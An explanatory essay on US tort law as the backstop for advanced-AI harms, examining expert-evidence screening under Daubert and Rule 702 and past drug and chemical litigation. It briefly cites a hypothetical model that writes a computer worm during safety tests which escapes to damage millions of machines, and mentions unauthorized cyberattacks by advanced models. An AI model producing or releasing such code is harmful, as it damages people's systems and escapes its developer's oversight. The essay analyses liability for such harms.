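# Can Courts Serve as the Backstop for Harms from Advanced AI?

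## What would it mean for courts to be the backstop for AI harms?

A backstop is the institution that deals with harm when other safeguards are missing or have failed. For advanced AI in the United States, that institution is mostly the courts, and mostly by default. Congress has passed no comprehensive statute on AI safety, so a person injured by an AI system has to sue under law that judges developed for older technologies. This is mainly tort law, which covers civil wrongs for which the injured person can ask a court for money or for an order against the wrongdoer. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that tort law applies to a new industry without new legislation. Everyone, including AI companies, already has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property.

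This may change soon. In February 2026, the law firm Baker Botts described a patchwork of state laws in place of a federal one in its *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Law Update* (2026), and Congress has not filled the gap since. Bills on AI safety are still in committee, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), and a new Congress convenes in January. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI firms, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Meanwhile, the harms are no longer hypothetical. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) mentions unauthorized cyberattacks by the most advanced models.

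Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, calls the existing advance rules "anemic" and concludes that tort law will do most of the governing until they improve. Scholars dispute whether that is a sound arrangement or a stopgap. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, thinks general law of this kind is ready for AI as it stands, while van der Merwe and colleagues think it can complement regulation but not replace it.

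### Four jobs

People who call the courts a backstop may mean different things. They may want courts to compensate victims, deter companies from carelessness with the threat of damages, bring out facts through lawsuits that a company would rather keep to itself, or stop dangerous conduct while it is still going on.

Courts can succeed at one of these jobs and fail at another. In January 2026, Google and the chatbot company Character Technologies agreed to settle *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about an underage user, along with four related cases. A settlement can compensate a family, but it ends the case before anyone decides whether the chatbot was defective. Deterrence can also work where compensation fails. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a thief who uses an AI system to steal a bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, and so will never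 sue the developer, even if other lawsuits have made that developer more careful.

Two of the jobs may even conflict. Ramakrishnan argues that fear of liability gives developers a reason not to investigate and disclose their models' risks, since a claimant's lawyer would look for a record of known risks. If this is right, the threat of liability that is supposed to make companies careful also makes them less open about risks that the public depends heavily on them to identify.

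### One claim, from filing to appeal

An invented case can illustrate the stages of a lawsuit. Ruth Calder is 71 and takes warfarin, a drug that thins the blood. She lets an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its user's behalf, manage her email, calendar and pharmacy account. Her doctor writes to tell her to switch from two tablets a day to one tablet of twice the strength. The agent orders the new tablets but leaves her daily reminder at two tablets. Three weeks later she has a bleed in the brain that permanently damages her speech.

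**Filing.** Calder's lawyer files a complaint against the developer and must choose a legal theory. Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care. Ramakrishnan considers it the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. Strict liability is liability for harm caused, even if the defendant took reasonable care. Courts impose it on a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, and are reluctant to add others. A version of it also applies to makers of defective products. Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014) dates the spread of this version to the 1960s and says it made it much easier for injured people to recover damages, before many states began to limit recovery again in the 1980s.

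Calder would probably plead both theories. Her products claim would allege a design defect, which claimants often prove by showing that a safer feasible design existed. She could easily describe one, an agent that asks the user to confirm before it acts on any message about medicine.

The developer usually starts by filing a **motion to dismiss**, arguing that Calder would have no case even if everything in her complaint were true. Many of the unsettled legal questions about AI come up at this stage, before anyone has looked at any evidence.

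One such argument is that software is not a product. Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026) explains that many courts have limited products liability to tangible things like cars and drugs, though some have recently extended it to software. The trial court in *Garcia* extended it to a chatbot, but only for claims about defects in the app, such as missing age checks. It dismissed parts of the claim that rested on what the chatbot expressed. Calder's lawyer would therefore focus on the missing confirmation step and say as little as possible about the reminder's wording.

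Another argument concerns the duty of care in negligence, which covers bodily injury but covers purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. It clearly covers Calder's brain injury. If the agent had emptied her savings account instead, she might have had no negligence claim, however careless the developer was. Ramakrishnan calls this the "remedial black-hole problem" and wants judges to fix it.

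Some defences are weaker than they look. A 2025 California statute prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. Defendants can also argue preemption, meaning that federal law displaces state law and lawsuits brought under it, but this argument has little basis while there is no general federal AI statute. However, Congress can specify how much state law a new statute displaces, so a few words in a future bill could decide whether claims like Calder's survive.

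**Discovery.** If the judge lets the case go on, each side must hand over relevant documents and data. For Calder, this means the agent's logs, the developer's test results, complaints from earlier users and the engineers' messages to one another about medication errors. A private person could not otherwise get this material. Ramakrishnan expects that where a model has behaved egregiously, the claimant will usually find enough in discovery to put a negligence case before a jury. But the cost and uncertainty of the search lower the settlement Calder can expect and may deter her from suing at all. Ramakrishnan would therefore let the jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction alone.

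Most viable claims settle, often once both sides have seen the documents. The public may never see those documents, because judges often let companies keep commercially sensitive material confidential.

Calder has to prove both general and specific causation. General causation means that the product can cause this kind of harm at all. Nobody disputes that too much warfarin causes bleeding, but the developer may well dispute that its agent drops dosing instructions in ordinary use, and may rerun her request a thousand times without seeing the error. Specific causation means that the product caused this claimant's harm. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) gives the basic test as whether the injury would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. If Calder had also fallen in her kitchen that week, the fall might have caused her brain bleed instead.

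She needs a doctor for the one question and a computer scientist for the other. The judge decides whether each expert's evidence is reliable enough for the jury to hear, which is called gatekeeping. Federal judges do this under the Daubert standard, named after a 1993 Supreme Court case. If the judge excludes her computer scientist, Calder's case probably won't go to trial.

**Trial.** Calder has the burden of proof, so she loses if the jury cannot decide. According to *An Introduction to American Tort Law*, the standard is a preponderance of the evidence, which means "more likely than not" and is far lower than the standard for a criminal conviction. In deciding whether the developer was careless, a jury would give considerable weight to industry practice. If rival agents all ask for confirmation before changing a prescription, the developer would have difficulty arguing that it was careful.

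If several hundred other users have brought similar claims, a judge may group them and hold a bellwether trial, an early trial of one case that both sides use to estimate what the rest are worth. If that case is Calder's, its outcome might determine how much the other users are paid for their injuries.

**Damages and orders.** A jury that sides with her will award money for her medical bills, lost earnings and suffering. It may also award punitive damages, an additional sum meant to punish and deter, though tort law otherwise aims to compensate. Her lawyer could also ask for an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. In this case, it might keep the agent away from prescriptions until the developer has fixed it. Judges in tort cases grant injunctions much less often than they award money, but an injunction is the only part of the case that would stop the conduct directly.

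**Appeal.** The losing side can appeal. Appeal judges mostly review the trial judge's legal rulings, such as the ruling that an agent is a product, and seldom reopen the jury's findings of fact. Their decision binds the trial courts below them, so a ruling in a dispute about one woman's tablets can set the law for an industry. But there is no appeal ruling if the parties settle first, and van der Merwe and colleagues report that reaching a final judgment often takes several years from filing, and sometimes decades.

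The claim described above is about as simple as AI claims get, with one victim, one developer and a bodily injury. Van der Merwe and colleagues also imagine a model that writes a computer worm during its developer's own safety tests. The worm escapes and damages millions of machines around the world. Claims for that damage would go through the same stages.

### Rules that apply before harm

Everything in Calder's lawsuit is ex post liability, meaning legal responsibility that a court imposes after the harm. The alternative is ex ante regulation, meaning rules, tests, licences or inspections that apply beforehand. Each of its main forms would have applied to Calder's agent at a different point. A safety standard could have required the confirmation step. Mandatory testing before release could have tried the agent on thousands of altered prescriptions. Under a licensing regime, the developer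 would have needed permission before connecting the agent to pharmacies. A disclosure rule would have made the developer publish the agent's known error rates, and an inspector might have found the complaints from earlier users.

American states have mostly chosen the lighter of these. According to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, California's law focuses on transparency from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. New York's combines incident reporting with an oversight office, and Illinois requires an independent audit of safety practices. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which follows the state bills up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding bills failed and that those that passed resemble existing industry practice. Elsewhere too, most risk management is voluntary. The second *International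 AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025.

A regulator can fine a company for skipping a required test even if the product never hurt anyone, whereas Calder has no claim until she is injured. But a regulator that acts before anyone is hurt has to decide on less evidence. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data leave people exposed. Courts mostly avoid the risk of acting too early because they always act after the harm.

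### How a court can fail

A court can fail as a backstop by blaming a harmless product, excusing a harmful one, or deciding too late to matter. Suppose the pharmacist had mislabelled Calder's bottle and the jury found against the developer anyway. The developer would pay for someone else's mistake, and other companies might withdraw agents that were helping people keep track of their medicines. If instead the agent was at fault, but the judge excluded a sound expert's testimony or the jury attributed the bleed to the fall, Calder would bear the loss and the agent would keep mishandling prescriptions.

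Delay hurts some of the four jobs more than others. A correct verdict after seven years still pays Calder something, if she is alive. It may have some deterrent value if the developer worried about it during those years. But it comes too late to stop the agent, because the developer will have replaced the model several times by then.

It is hard for courts to reduce one kind of failure without adding to another. A judge who demands more proof from claimants will blame fewer harmless products and excuse more harmful ones. The "more likely than not" rule treats those two errors as about equally bad. That seems reasonable for a dispute over one injury, but much less obviously so when millions of people use the product. Better evidence reduces both errors but takes time to produce, which delays the decision.

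It can also be hard to tell when a court has failed. Delay is easy to measure, but showing that a jury blamed a harmless product requires better evidence than the verdict, usually from later science. Researchers can often provide that evidence for a drug that millions of people took, sometimes long after the lawsuits are over. If a developer has withdrawn an AI model, however, researchers may have nothing left to test.

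## How do judges screen expert evidence, and how well do they understand it?

For most of the twentieth century, an American judge deciding whether to admit Ruth Calder's computer scientist would have asked whether other specialists accepted his method. The test comes from *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 decision by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. A murder defendant wanted to support his plea of innocence with results from an early lie detector, and the court excluded them because the technique was not yet generally accepted in its field. The *Frye* test is easy for judges to apply, because they only have to find out what the specialists think. But it can exclude a sound method that is too new to be widely accepted, and admit a bad one that all its practitioners believe in.

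In 1993, the Supreme Court replaced *Frye* in the federal courts with *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a case about a drug for morning sickness. Under *Daubert*, judges must decide for themselves whether scientific testimony is reliable. The Court suggested that they consider whether the expert's theory can be tested and has been, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, how often the method gives wrong answers, whether there are standards for using it, and whether specialists generally accept it, which had been the test under *Frye*.

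State courts did not have to follow *Daubert*. *The Gatekeeper's Toolbox* (Jurs, 2015) explains that many states adopted something like it and others kept *Frye*. Calder's expert could therefore face either test, depending on where she sues.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997) dealt with what a judge may do when an expert's sources do not support the conclusion. Robert Joiner was an electrician who often had to put his hands and arms into transformer fluid, some of which turned out to contain PCBs, a hazardous group of chemicals. He developed lung cancer, but he had also smoked for about eight years. His experts blamed the PCBs, partly because infant mice had developed cancer after researchers injected them with massive doses. They also cited four studies of people. In the first, the researchers declined to blame PCBs for the extra lung cancer deaths. In the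 second, the increase was not statistically significant. The third did not mention PCBs, and the people in the fourth had also eaten toxic rice oil.

The trial judge excluded the experts and gave judgment for the companies without a trial. The Supreme Court held that excluding them was within the judge's discretion. In *Daubert*, the Court had told judges to look at an expert's methods, not conclusions. It now added that a judge may find "simply too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion proffered."

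*Joiner* also held that appeal courts should review these rulings only for abuse of discretion, which means leaving them alone unless they are plainly wrong. Two trial judges can therefore hear the same expert and rule in opposite ways, and both rulings can survive an appeal. When an appeal court lets one judge's view of an expert stand, its decision settles very little about the science for later cases.

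*Daubert* left some doubt about whether judges also had to screen experts who are not scientists. *Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael* (1999) involved a tire expert's disputed testimony about a fatal blowout. The U.S. Supreme Court extended the judge's screening duty to every kind of expert, including engineers who rely more on experience than on published research. Experts must be as rigorous in court as they would be in their ordinary work. The duty would cover most of the people who might testify about how Calder's agent was built.

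### The 2023 amendment

The *Daubert* standard is now part of Federal Rule of Evidence 702. Since 2000, the rule has required expert testimony to be based on sufficient facts or data and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. Many judges nevertheless left it to the jury to decide whether the facts were sufficient and the methods reliably applied. They reasoned that the other side could point out a weak factual basis in cross-examination. For decades, binding precedent required trial judges in the Eighth Circuit, which covers part of the Midwest, to take this approach.

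Capra (2024), in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, puts some of the blame on *Daubert* itself. Capra, the reporter to the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules, thinks there is "language in Daubert for everyone." Judges who wanted to admit more evidence could quote the opinion's remark that cross-examination is the remedy for "shaky but admissible" evidence, while those who wanted to admit less could cite a footnote requiring proof of reliability by a preponderance of the evidence.

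The 2023 amendment moved that requirement into the rule. The party offering an expert must now show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets every condition. The committee also reworded the last condition so that judges would look at the opinion itself and exclude it if it goes further than the expert's method can support.

Suppose Calder's computer scientist reran her request two hundred times, and the judge cannot decide whether that was enough. Under the old habit, the scientist would testify and the developer's lawyer would argue that two hundred runs were too few. The amended rule requires an undecided judge to exclude the testimony. The judge still isn't supposed to decide whether the scientist is right, so two experts who contradict each other can both be reliable enough for the jury to hear.

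Lawyers for claimants objected that the threshold was too high. Many argued that existing law presumed expert testimony to be reliable and that the amendment would change this. Capra replies that the law never presumed this, and that the objection proved the amendment was necessary.

The amended Rule 702 has at least changed what appeal judges write. *Amended Rule 702 in 2025* (Mickus, 2025) collects the decisions. Mickus is a defence lawyer who campaigns for strict screening, but the rulings are clear enough. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, used to tell judges to apply the rule with a "liberal thrust" in favour of admission. In August 2025, it said that no presumption of admission exists. The Federal Circuit threw out a verdict of more than $20 million against Google because the trial judge had admitted an expert's testimony without checking whether the facts supported it. A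 later update, *Amended Rule 702 in 2025–26* (Mickus, Gray and colleagues), reports that "arguably" ten of the thirteen federal appeal courts now apply the rule as its drafters intended.

The Fourth Circuit took the opposite view in *Sommerville v. Union Carbide*. Over the dissent of its chief judge, it reversed a trial judge who had excluded an expert for lack of a factual basis, and held that the jury should decide that issue. The business lobby asked the Supreme Court to take the case, but the Court declined in May 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber's *Sommerville v. Union Carbide Corp* (2026). A judge in Maryland may therefore still leave the question to the jury, while a judge in California has to decide it.

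There is less sign of change in the trial courts, although the available counts cover only patent cases. *How Amended Rule 702 Affects Testimony In Patent Litigation* (Ta, Burns and Azih, 2025) compares all the written rulings on experts in four busy patent districts in 2022, the year before the amendment, and 2024, the year after. Judges excluded at least some of the evidence in 55% of the 55 rulings in 2022 and 59% of the 31 rulings in 2024. Fifteen of the 2024 rulings still referred to the 2000 version of the rule without mentioning the amendment. *Patent damages* (2025), a nationwide count of rulings on damages experts by the consultancy CRA, found that judges excluded some or all of the evidence in about 41% of rulings in 2023 and about 46% in 2024. With about 160 rulings a year, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

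Even if the exclusion rate stayed flat, judges could be applying a stricter test, because lawyers may have responded to the amendment by no longer offering their weakest experts. Patent disputes are also a poor guide to injury cases, since they are mostly between companies that can afford good experts. In May 2026, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafted the amendment, proposed adding the same standard of proof to the general rule on admitting evidence. It postponed a separate rule for AI output that a party offers without an expert.

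### Testing the judges

All of this assumes that judges can recognise unreliable science. Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001) tested this in *Asking the gatekeepers*, a telephone and postal survey of a representative sample of 400 state court judges. The judges overwhelmingly supported their gatekeeping role, but only 5% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, the idea that a scientific theory must be open to being proved wrong. Only 4% clearly understood error rate, how often a method gives a wrong answer. They gave the most weight to general acceptance, which they could assess without understanding the method.

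An experiment published a year earlier tested something closer to how judges screen evidence. Margaret Bull Kovera and Bradley McAuliff asked Florida judges whether they would admit an expert's research in a hostile workplace case. Some judges read about a well-designed study, and others read about a version with a serious flaw, such as a missing control group. The flaws had little effect on their decisions. This is more worrying than the survey result, because a judge who can't define a control group may still notice that a study needs one.

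Jurs later surveyed judges in six states and found a similar preference for general acceptance. About 96% called it helpful in deciding whether an expert was reliable, compared with 70% for error rate, the lowest share for any *Daubert* factor. Only 158 of the 996 judges he invited completed the survey, and those who did were probably more interested in the subject than the rest.

Meixner and Diamond (2014), in *The Hidden Daubert Factor*, offer a more favourable account. They suspected that earlier researchers had missed much of what judges do, because a judge can discuss how a method might go wrong without using the words "error rate." In 208 federal trial court cases, they counted the words that judges devoted to each consideration. When they included discussions of error that didn't use that term, error was the factor that judges analysed most often and at greatest length, and this analysis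 predicted whether the judge admitted the expert's testimony.

That is good evidence that federal judges engage with the substance of an expert's method, but weaker evidence that they assess it correctly. A judge may decide first and write the analysis afterwards to justify the result, in which case the analysis would predict the ruling just as well. A long analysis can also be wrong. Neither the surveys nor the word counts show how often judges make mistakes, because neither compares real rulings with what independent scientists would have decided about the same experts.

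### When a judge studies the science

A recent appeal suggests that better-informed judges may not solve the problem. In the Second Circuit's *Rutledge v. Walgreen Co* (2026), families had sued the makers and sellers of acetaminophen, the painkiller in Tylenol, claiming that exposure in the womb had caused autism or attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Some studies have found an association, but none has established that the drug is the cause. The trial judge, Denise Cote, reviewed the research in detail, excluded all five of the claimants' experts and gave judgment for the companies in about 550 cases. In July 2026, the appeal court called her review "thorough and well-documented" but held that she had gone too far in excluding three of the five experts.

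Its main criticism was that she had replaced the scientists' standards with her own. The most important expert was Andrea Baccarelli, an epidemiologist and dean of Harvard's school of public health. Cote had faulted him because none of the studies recorded the doses that women took. Researchers cannot ethically test doses on pregnant women, so they, like Baccarelli, use the number of days a woman took the drug as a substitute. She had also faulted him because nobody knows the biological process by which the drug would cause autism or ADHD. But the Bradford Hill criteria, which epidemiologists use to judge whether an association is causal, call only for a plausible process. She had also objected to his analysing the two conditions together, although scientists at Johnson & Johnson, one of the defendants, had grouped them in an internal review.

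The appeal court upheld the judge's rulings on the other two experts. One had said that use for 28 or more days during pregnancy was dangerous, but he never explained how he got that number from the studies.

Alexander (2026), in *Second Circuit Disappoints with Big Reversal*, argues that the court asked whether the experts used generally accepted methods when it should have asked whether they applied those methods reliably. The criticism is partly fair, because the court relied heavily on what other epidemiologists do, which comes close to the old *Frye* test of general acceptance. But the court also excluded two experts because of how they had applied their methods, so it had not abandoned the stricter test.

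Cote clearly knew what an error rate was, so whoever is right about *Rutledge*, she did not have the difficulty that Gatowski and colleagues measured. If the appeal court is right, she lacked a working epidemiologist's sense of which flaws matter and which ones everybody in the field has to live with. A judge is unlikely to pick that up from a short course in scientific method.

### Help from the parties

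The surveys also tested judges without the help they have in a real case. When a party challenges an expert, the judge gets written arguments from both sides and usually a report from an opposing expert. Of the judges in Jurs' survey who had ruled on such a challenge, 86% had held a hearing with testimony, and 54% had questioned a witness themselves.

For *The State of Science in the Courtroom*, Petroff (2025) interviewed seven current and retired federal judges about how they handle scientific evidence. Four relied on the Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence, a guide for judges written by scientists and lawyers. Three held tutorials in which both sides took them through the basic science. One asked the lead experts to spend a morning explaining only what they agreed on. This seems an especially good idea, since it removes much of the incentive to exaggerate.

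These judges were probably better at this than most, as many were advising on the manual's new edition. Even so, they complained that they had little time to learn a field while hundreds of other cases waited. Two thought that many judges and most of their law clerks did not know the manual existed. One said that the experts were advocates hired by each side, and that this left nobody objective to inform the judge.

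Lawyers seem to choose experts for their certainty. Capra quotes Judge Lewis Kaplan, who cites a survey in which 84% of lawyers said that, when choosing an expert, it was important how adamantly the expert supported their position. An opposing expert can correct some of the resulting exaggeration. But a judge who hears two confident experts and cannot follow the dispute may choose between them by their credentials or manner.

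### What jurors make of it

In its note to the 2023 amendment, the committee justifies screening because jurors may lack the knowledge to tell when an expert's conclusions go beyond what the method supports. Judges may lack that knowledge too, but they can read the studies, ask questions and take weeks to decide. Jurors mostly have to rely on what they hear in court, in the order the lawyers choose.

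Judges and juries usually reach the same result. For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked the judges in more than 3,500 criminal trials how they would have decided. The judges agreed with the jury's verdict in about 78% of the trials, and no less often in cases they considered difficult. This suggests that juries generally follow the evidence. But few of those trials depended on disputed science, and agreement does not show that either the judge or the jury was right, since an overconfident expert may well mislead both.

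Much therefore depends on cross-examination, which *Daubert* treats as the main protection against weak evidence that gets past the judge. It can work. In a 2015 experiment by Jacqueline Austin and Margaret Bull Kovera, mock jurors took account of a missing control group when the cross-examining lawyer had explained the problem. But the lawyer has to know about the flaw first, and in a technical case that usually means paying another expert to find it.

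### Who can pay for it

Money therefore matters at every stage, because the judge's questions, the jury's doubts and the opposing expert's corrections all depend on what each side can afford to prepare. The families in *Rutledge* could present six experts during the litigation because hundreds of them shared the cost. Calder has one claim, and her computer scientist may need weeks of work and access to the agent before he can give testimony that would survive a challenge. The developer already employs people who know the system, and it can also afford to hire outside experts and challenge Calder's.

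A defendant that cannot pay to challenge an expert, such as a small company, would have the opposite problem and may face testimony that nobody has screened. Judges do not have to examine an expert's reliability unless somebody objects, and two-thirds of the judges in Jurs' survey said they saw such objections in no more than 5% of cases with experts.

A judge could offset an imbalance between the parties by appointing an independent expert, but few do. Only 9 of the judges in Jurs' survey had ever used one to decide a challenge to expert evidence, although some courts have appointed panels of scientists for large groups of drug and medical device cases.

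Screening mistakes also hurt the claimant more than the developer. Every state requires the claimant in a complex product case to supply some evidence of general causation. If the judge wrongly admits Calder's expert, the developer can still cross-examine him, call its own experts and persuade the jury. But Calder has nothing to put before a jury if her expert is wrongly excluded, and her only remedy is to appeal to a court that will usually defer to the judge's decision.

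## Did courts get the science right in cases about drugs and chemicals?

In some drug and chemical cases, we can compare the court's answer with later epidemiology. Final judgments agree with it fairly well, but the courts' record looks worse if it includes what companies paid and which products they stopped selling, because companies usually made those decisions long before a final judgment.

### Bendectin

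Bendectin was a morning-sickness pill that the company Merrell sold in the United States from the 1950s. At its peak, a quarter or more of pregnant American women took it. From 1977, families sued Merrell, claiming the pill had caused their children's birth defects, often missing or shortened limbs. *Daubert* was one of these cases.

The families' suspicion was understandable. About 3% of babies have a major birth defect whatever their mothers take. If a quarter of pregnant women in a country with 3.5 million births a year take the same pill, about 26,000 babies a year will have been exposed to it and have a major defect, even if the pill is harmless. The families also had reason to distrust Merrell, which had supplied American doctors with thalidomide, a drug that did cause limb defects, and had falsified test results for a cholesterol drug.

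The families' experts relied on animal experiments, Bendectin's chemical similarity to other substances, and unpublished reanalyses of other researchers' data. By the time *Daubert* reached the Supreme Court, Merrell could cite more than 30 published studies of over 130,000 patients, none of which had found that Bendectin caused birth defects in humans. In 1994, Paul McKeigue and colleagues pooled 27 studies and estimated that exposed babies had 0.95 times the risk of unexposed babies, meaning no added risk.

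Juries mostly agreed with Merrell. In 1985, a federal judge in Ohio had a single jury decide causation for more than 800 cases and kept the affected children out of the courtroom. The jury found for Merrell. Some juries that heard one family's whole case awarded damages, including $95 million from a jury in Washington, D.C., in 1987. Judges overturned all of these awards, a few of them more than ten years after the verdict.

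By then Bendectin had long been off the market. Merrell stopped selling it in 1983 because of the cost of lawsuits and insurance. If the pill had been causing birth defects, they should then have become rarer. They did not, but hospital admissions for severe vomiting in pregnancy roughly doubled. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the same combination of ingredients again in 2013, under the name Diclegis, so American women went without the drug for thirty years even though the courts reached the right answer about it.

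### Why a doubled risk came to mean "more likely than not"

In 1995, after the Supreme Court sent *Daubert* back, the Ninth Circuit again excluded the families' experts, partly because none of them claimed that Bendectin more than doubled the risk of birth defects.

That threshold comes from arithmetic. Relative risk is the rate of a disease among people exposed to a product, divided by the rate among similar unexposed people. Suppose 100 people in an exposed group would have fallen ill anyway. If the relative risk is 1.5, 150 fall ill, and the product accounts for 50 of them, or a third. For any relative risk RR above 1, the product's share of cases is (RR − 1) / RR.

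| Relative risk | Cases without the product | Cases with it | Share due to the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 100 | 120 | 17% |
| 1.5 | 100 | 150 | 33% |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 67% |

A claimant has to show that the product more likely than not caused her illness. If nothing distinguishes her from the other patients, the chance that the product caused it is the share in the last column, which exceeds 50% only when the relative risk exceeds 2. A federal judge in California reasoned this way in 1982, in a case about the 1976 swine flu vaccine and Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. Many courts have since adopted the argument.

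The rule is about specific causation, and courts go wrong when they use it to decide general causation. A relative risk of 1.5, if it is real, means that the product makes some people ill, though the figure can't be used to identify them.

This can have strange results. If 1,000 of the people taking a drug would have developed a certain disease anyway, a relative risk of 1.8 means the drug causes 800 extra cases. Each patient with the disease has only a 44% chance of being one of those extra cases, so nobody wins and the company pays nothing. At a relative risk of 2.2, the drug causes 1,200 extra cases and each patient's chance is 55%, so all 2,200 patients can win, including the 1,000 whom the drug did not harm. The difference between the two risks is modest and well within the error of most studies, but it takes the company from paying for none of the harm to paying for nearly twice as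 much as it caused.

The rule also assumes that each claimant is average. Someone who took ten times the usual dose may have a good claim even if the relative risk across all users is 1.4, and a heavy smoker with lung cancer may have a weak claim even if it is 2.5. The Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which some of the judges Petroff interviewed relied on, explains that inferring one person's risk from a group's depends on assumptions like this one.

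The epidemiologist Sander Greenland raised a deeper objection in 1999. The formula counts only extra cases, and a product can injure people without adding any. Suppose that 100 people would have developed a disease at 70, and a chemical makes them develop it at 55. By age 80, they have had the same number of cases as a similar group that wasn't exposed, but each of them has lost fifteen healthy years. Case counts usually don't show how often this happens, so a relative risk below 2 doesn't prove that the product probably left a particular claimant unharmed.

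### Breast implants

Some juries in the Bendectin cases disregarded the existing studies, but juries in the early breast implant trials had hardly any epidemiology to consider. Companies had sold silicone implants since the 1960s, before the FDA regulated medical devices. Women claimed that leaking silicone caused their immune systems to attack their own connective tissue, producing diseases such as lupus and scleroderma. Their doctors had case reports and a plausible mechanism. The companies had no good safety studies to offer in response, and their internal documents showed that employees had worried about leaks.

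In December 1991, a California jury awarded Mariann Hopkins $7.3 million against Dow Corning, which had made her silicone breast implants. The next month, the FDA asked companies to suspend sales of the implants. A Texas jury awarded $25 million in another case at the end of 1992, and in 1994 the manufacturers agreed to a settlement of about $4.25 billion. More than 400,000 women registered for it, and Dow Corning filed for bankruptcy in 1995.

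The first large controlled study appeared in June 1994, a few months after the main manufacturers had agreed to the settlement terms. Sherine Gabriel and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic compared 749 women who had implants with 1,498 who did not. Five women with implants and ten without developed one of the diseases studied, a relative risk of 1.06. But with so few cases, the true relative risk could have been anywhere from about a third to nearly three, so this study alone could not rule out a doubled risk.

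An increase in a rare disease is generally hard to detect. If a disease strikes 2 in 100,000 women a year, researchers would have to follow more than 100,000 women with breast implants for ten years, and as many without, to have a good chance of detecting a doubling. Nobody can produce that evidence in time for a trial. Studies accumulated and settled the matter, and in 1999 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the American government, concluded that implants did not cause connective tissue disease. The FDA let silicone implants back on the general market in 2006.

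The implants did cause harm, though. The Institute of Medicine found that ruptures, infections and painful hardening around the implant were common. In 2011, the FDA reported a possible link between implants and a rare lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. Doctors now accept that link. The cancer occurs mostly with textured implants, and one manufacturer recalled its textured models in 2019. Some researchers have also looked again at whether implants cause immune disease, with inconsistent results. Juries were probably right that the companies had tested their product carelessly, but they awarded most of the money for a disease that the implants probably did not cause.

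### Scientists chosen by the judge

*Neutral Science Panels* (Hooper, Cecil and Willging, 2001) compares what happened when two judges in the implant litigation looked for scientists whom neither side had hired.

In Oregon, Judge Robert Jones had about 70 cases and 25 motions to exclude the women's experts. A medical school professor helped him find four advisers in immunology, epidemiology, rheumatology and biochemistry. They attended the hearing or received a briefing on it and watched videotaped arguments from both sides. Each then answered the judge's written questions, such as whether the data supported the experts' conclusions. The work took about four months and cost about $76,000, which the parties shared.

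Three of the advisers found little scientific support for what the women's experts had said. The epidemiologist, however, thought the women's epidemiologists had generally used accepted methods. Jones excluded those experts anyway. He held in *Hall v. Baxter Healthcare Corp* (U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon, 1996) that the women needed evidence of a risk more than twice the normal one. This was a legal threshold, so the adviser's opinion of the methods did not decide the point.

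Sam Pointer, the Alabama judge in charge of some 27,000 federal implant cases, wanted testimony that other judges could use at trials across the country. His panel also had four scientists and took three years. Lawyers questioned the scientists in two rounds of depositions, asked for their personal notes, and tried to have one member disqualified and the whole panel discharged. The panel cost about $1 million, and the lawyers for its members cost over $1 million more. In 1998, the panel reported that the evidence did not show that implants caused the diseases.

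Hooper and colleagues found that both panels' conclusions agreed with those of independent scientific bodies that later examined related questions. These bodies read many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the panels were right than it would be if they had collected new data. Still, few other methods of handling experts in court have such good evidence of their accuracy.

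The paper nevertheless recommended panels only for extraordinary cases, because they are expensive and slow and suitable scientists are hard to recruit. The expense per claim depends on how many claims share a panel. Pointer's panel cost about $75 per case, in litigation that had already produced a settlement of billions. Jones' panel cost more than $1,000 per case, and if Ruth Calder's judge appointed a similar panel for her claim alone, it might cost more than the damages for many injuries. Pointer's panel, though, reported only after the manufacturers had agreed to pay and the largest of them had gone bankrupt.

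Judges rarely appoint experts, and money is only one reason. In a 1993 survey, Cecil and Willging found that only about one in five federal judges had ever done so. Many felt that the parties should choose the evidence, or realised too late that they needed help. The judges also reported that the outcome almost always agreed with the appointed expert's advice. This suggests that an expert who is wrong or not neutral could easily decide the case, because the parties would struggle to persuade anyone to disregard an expert the judge had chosen.

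### PFOA, where a settlement paid for the science

DuPont used the chemical PFOA (also called C8) to make Teflon at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia, and PFOA got into the drinking water on both sides of the Ohio River. The lawyer Robert Bilott learned of PFOA from documents DuPont had to hand over in a lawsuit about a farmer's dying cattle. In 2001, residents brought a class action. They could prove they had drunk the chemical, but hardly anyone outside the industry had studied what it did to people.

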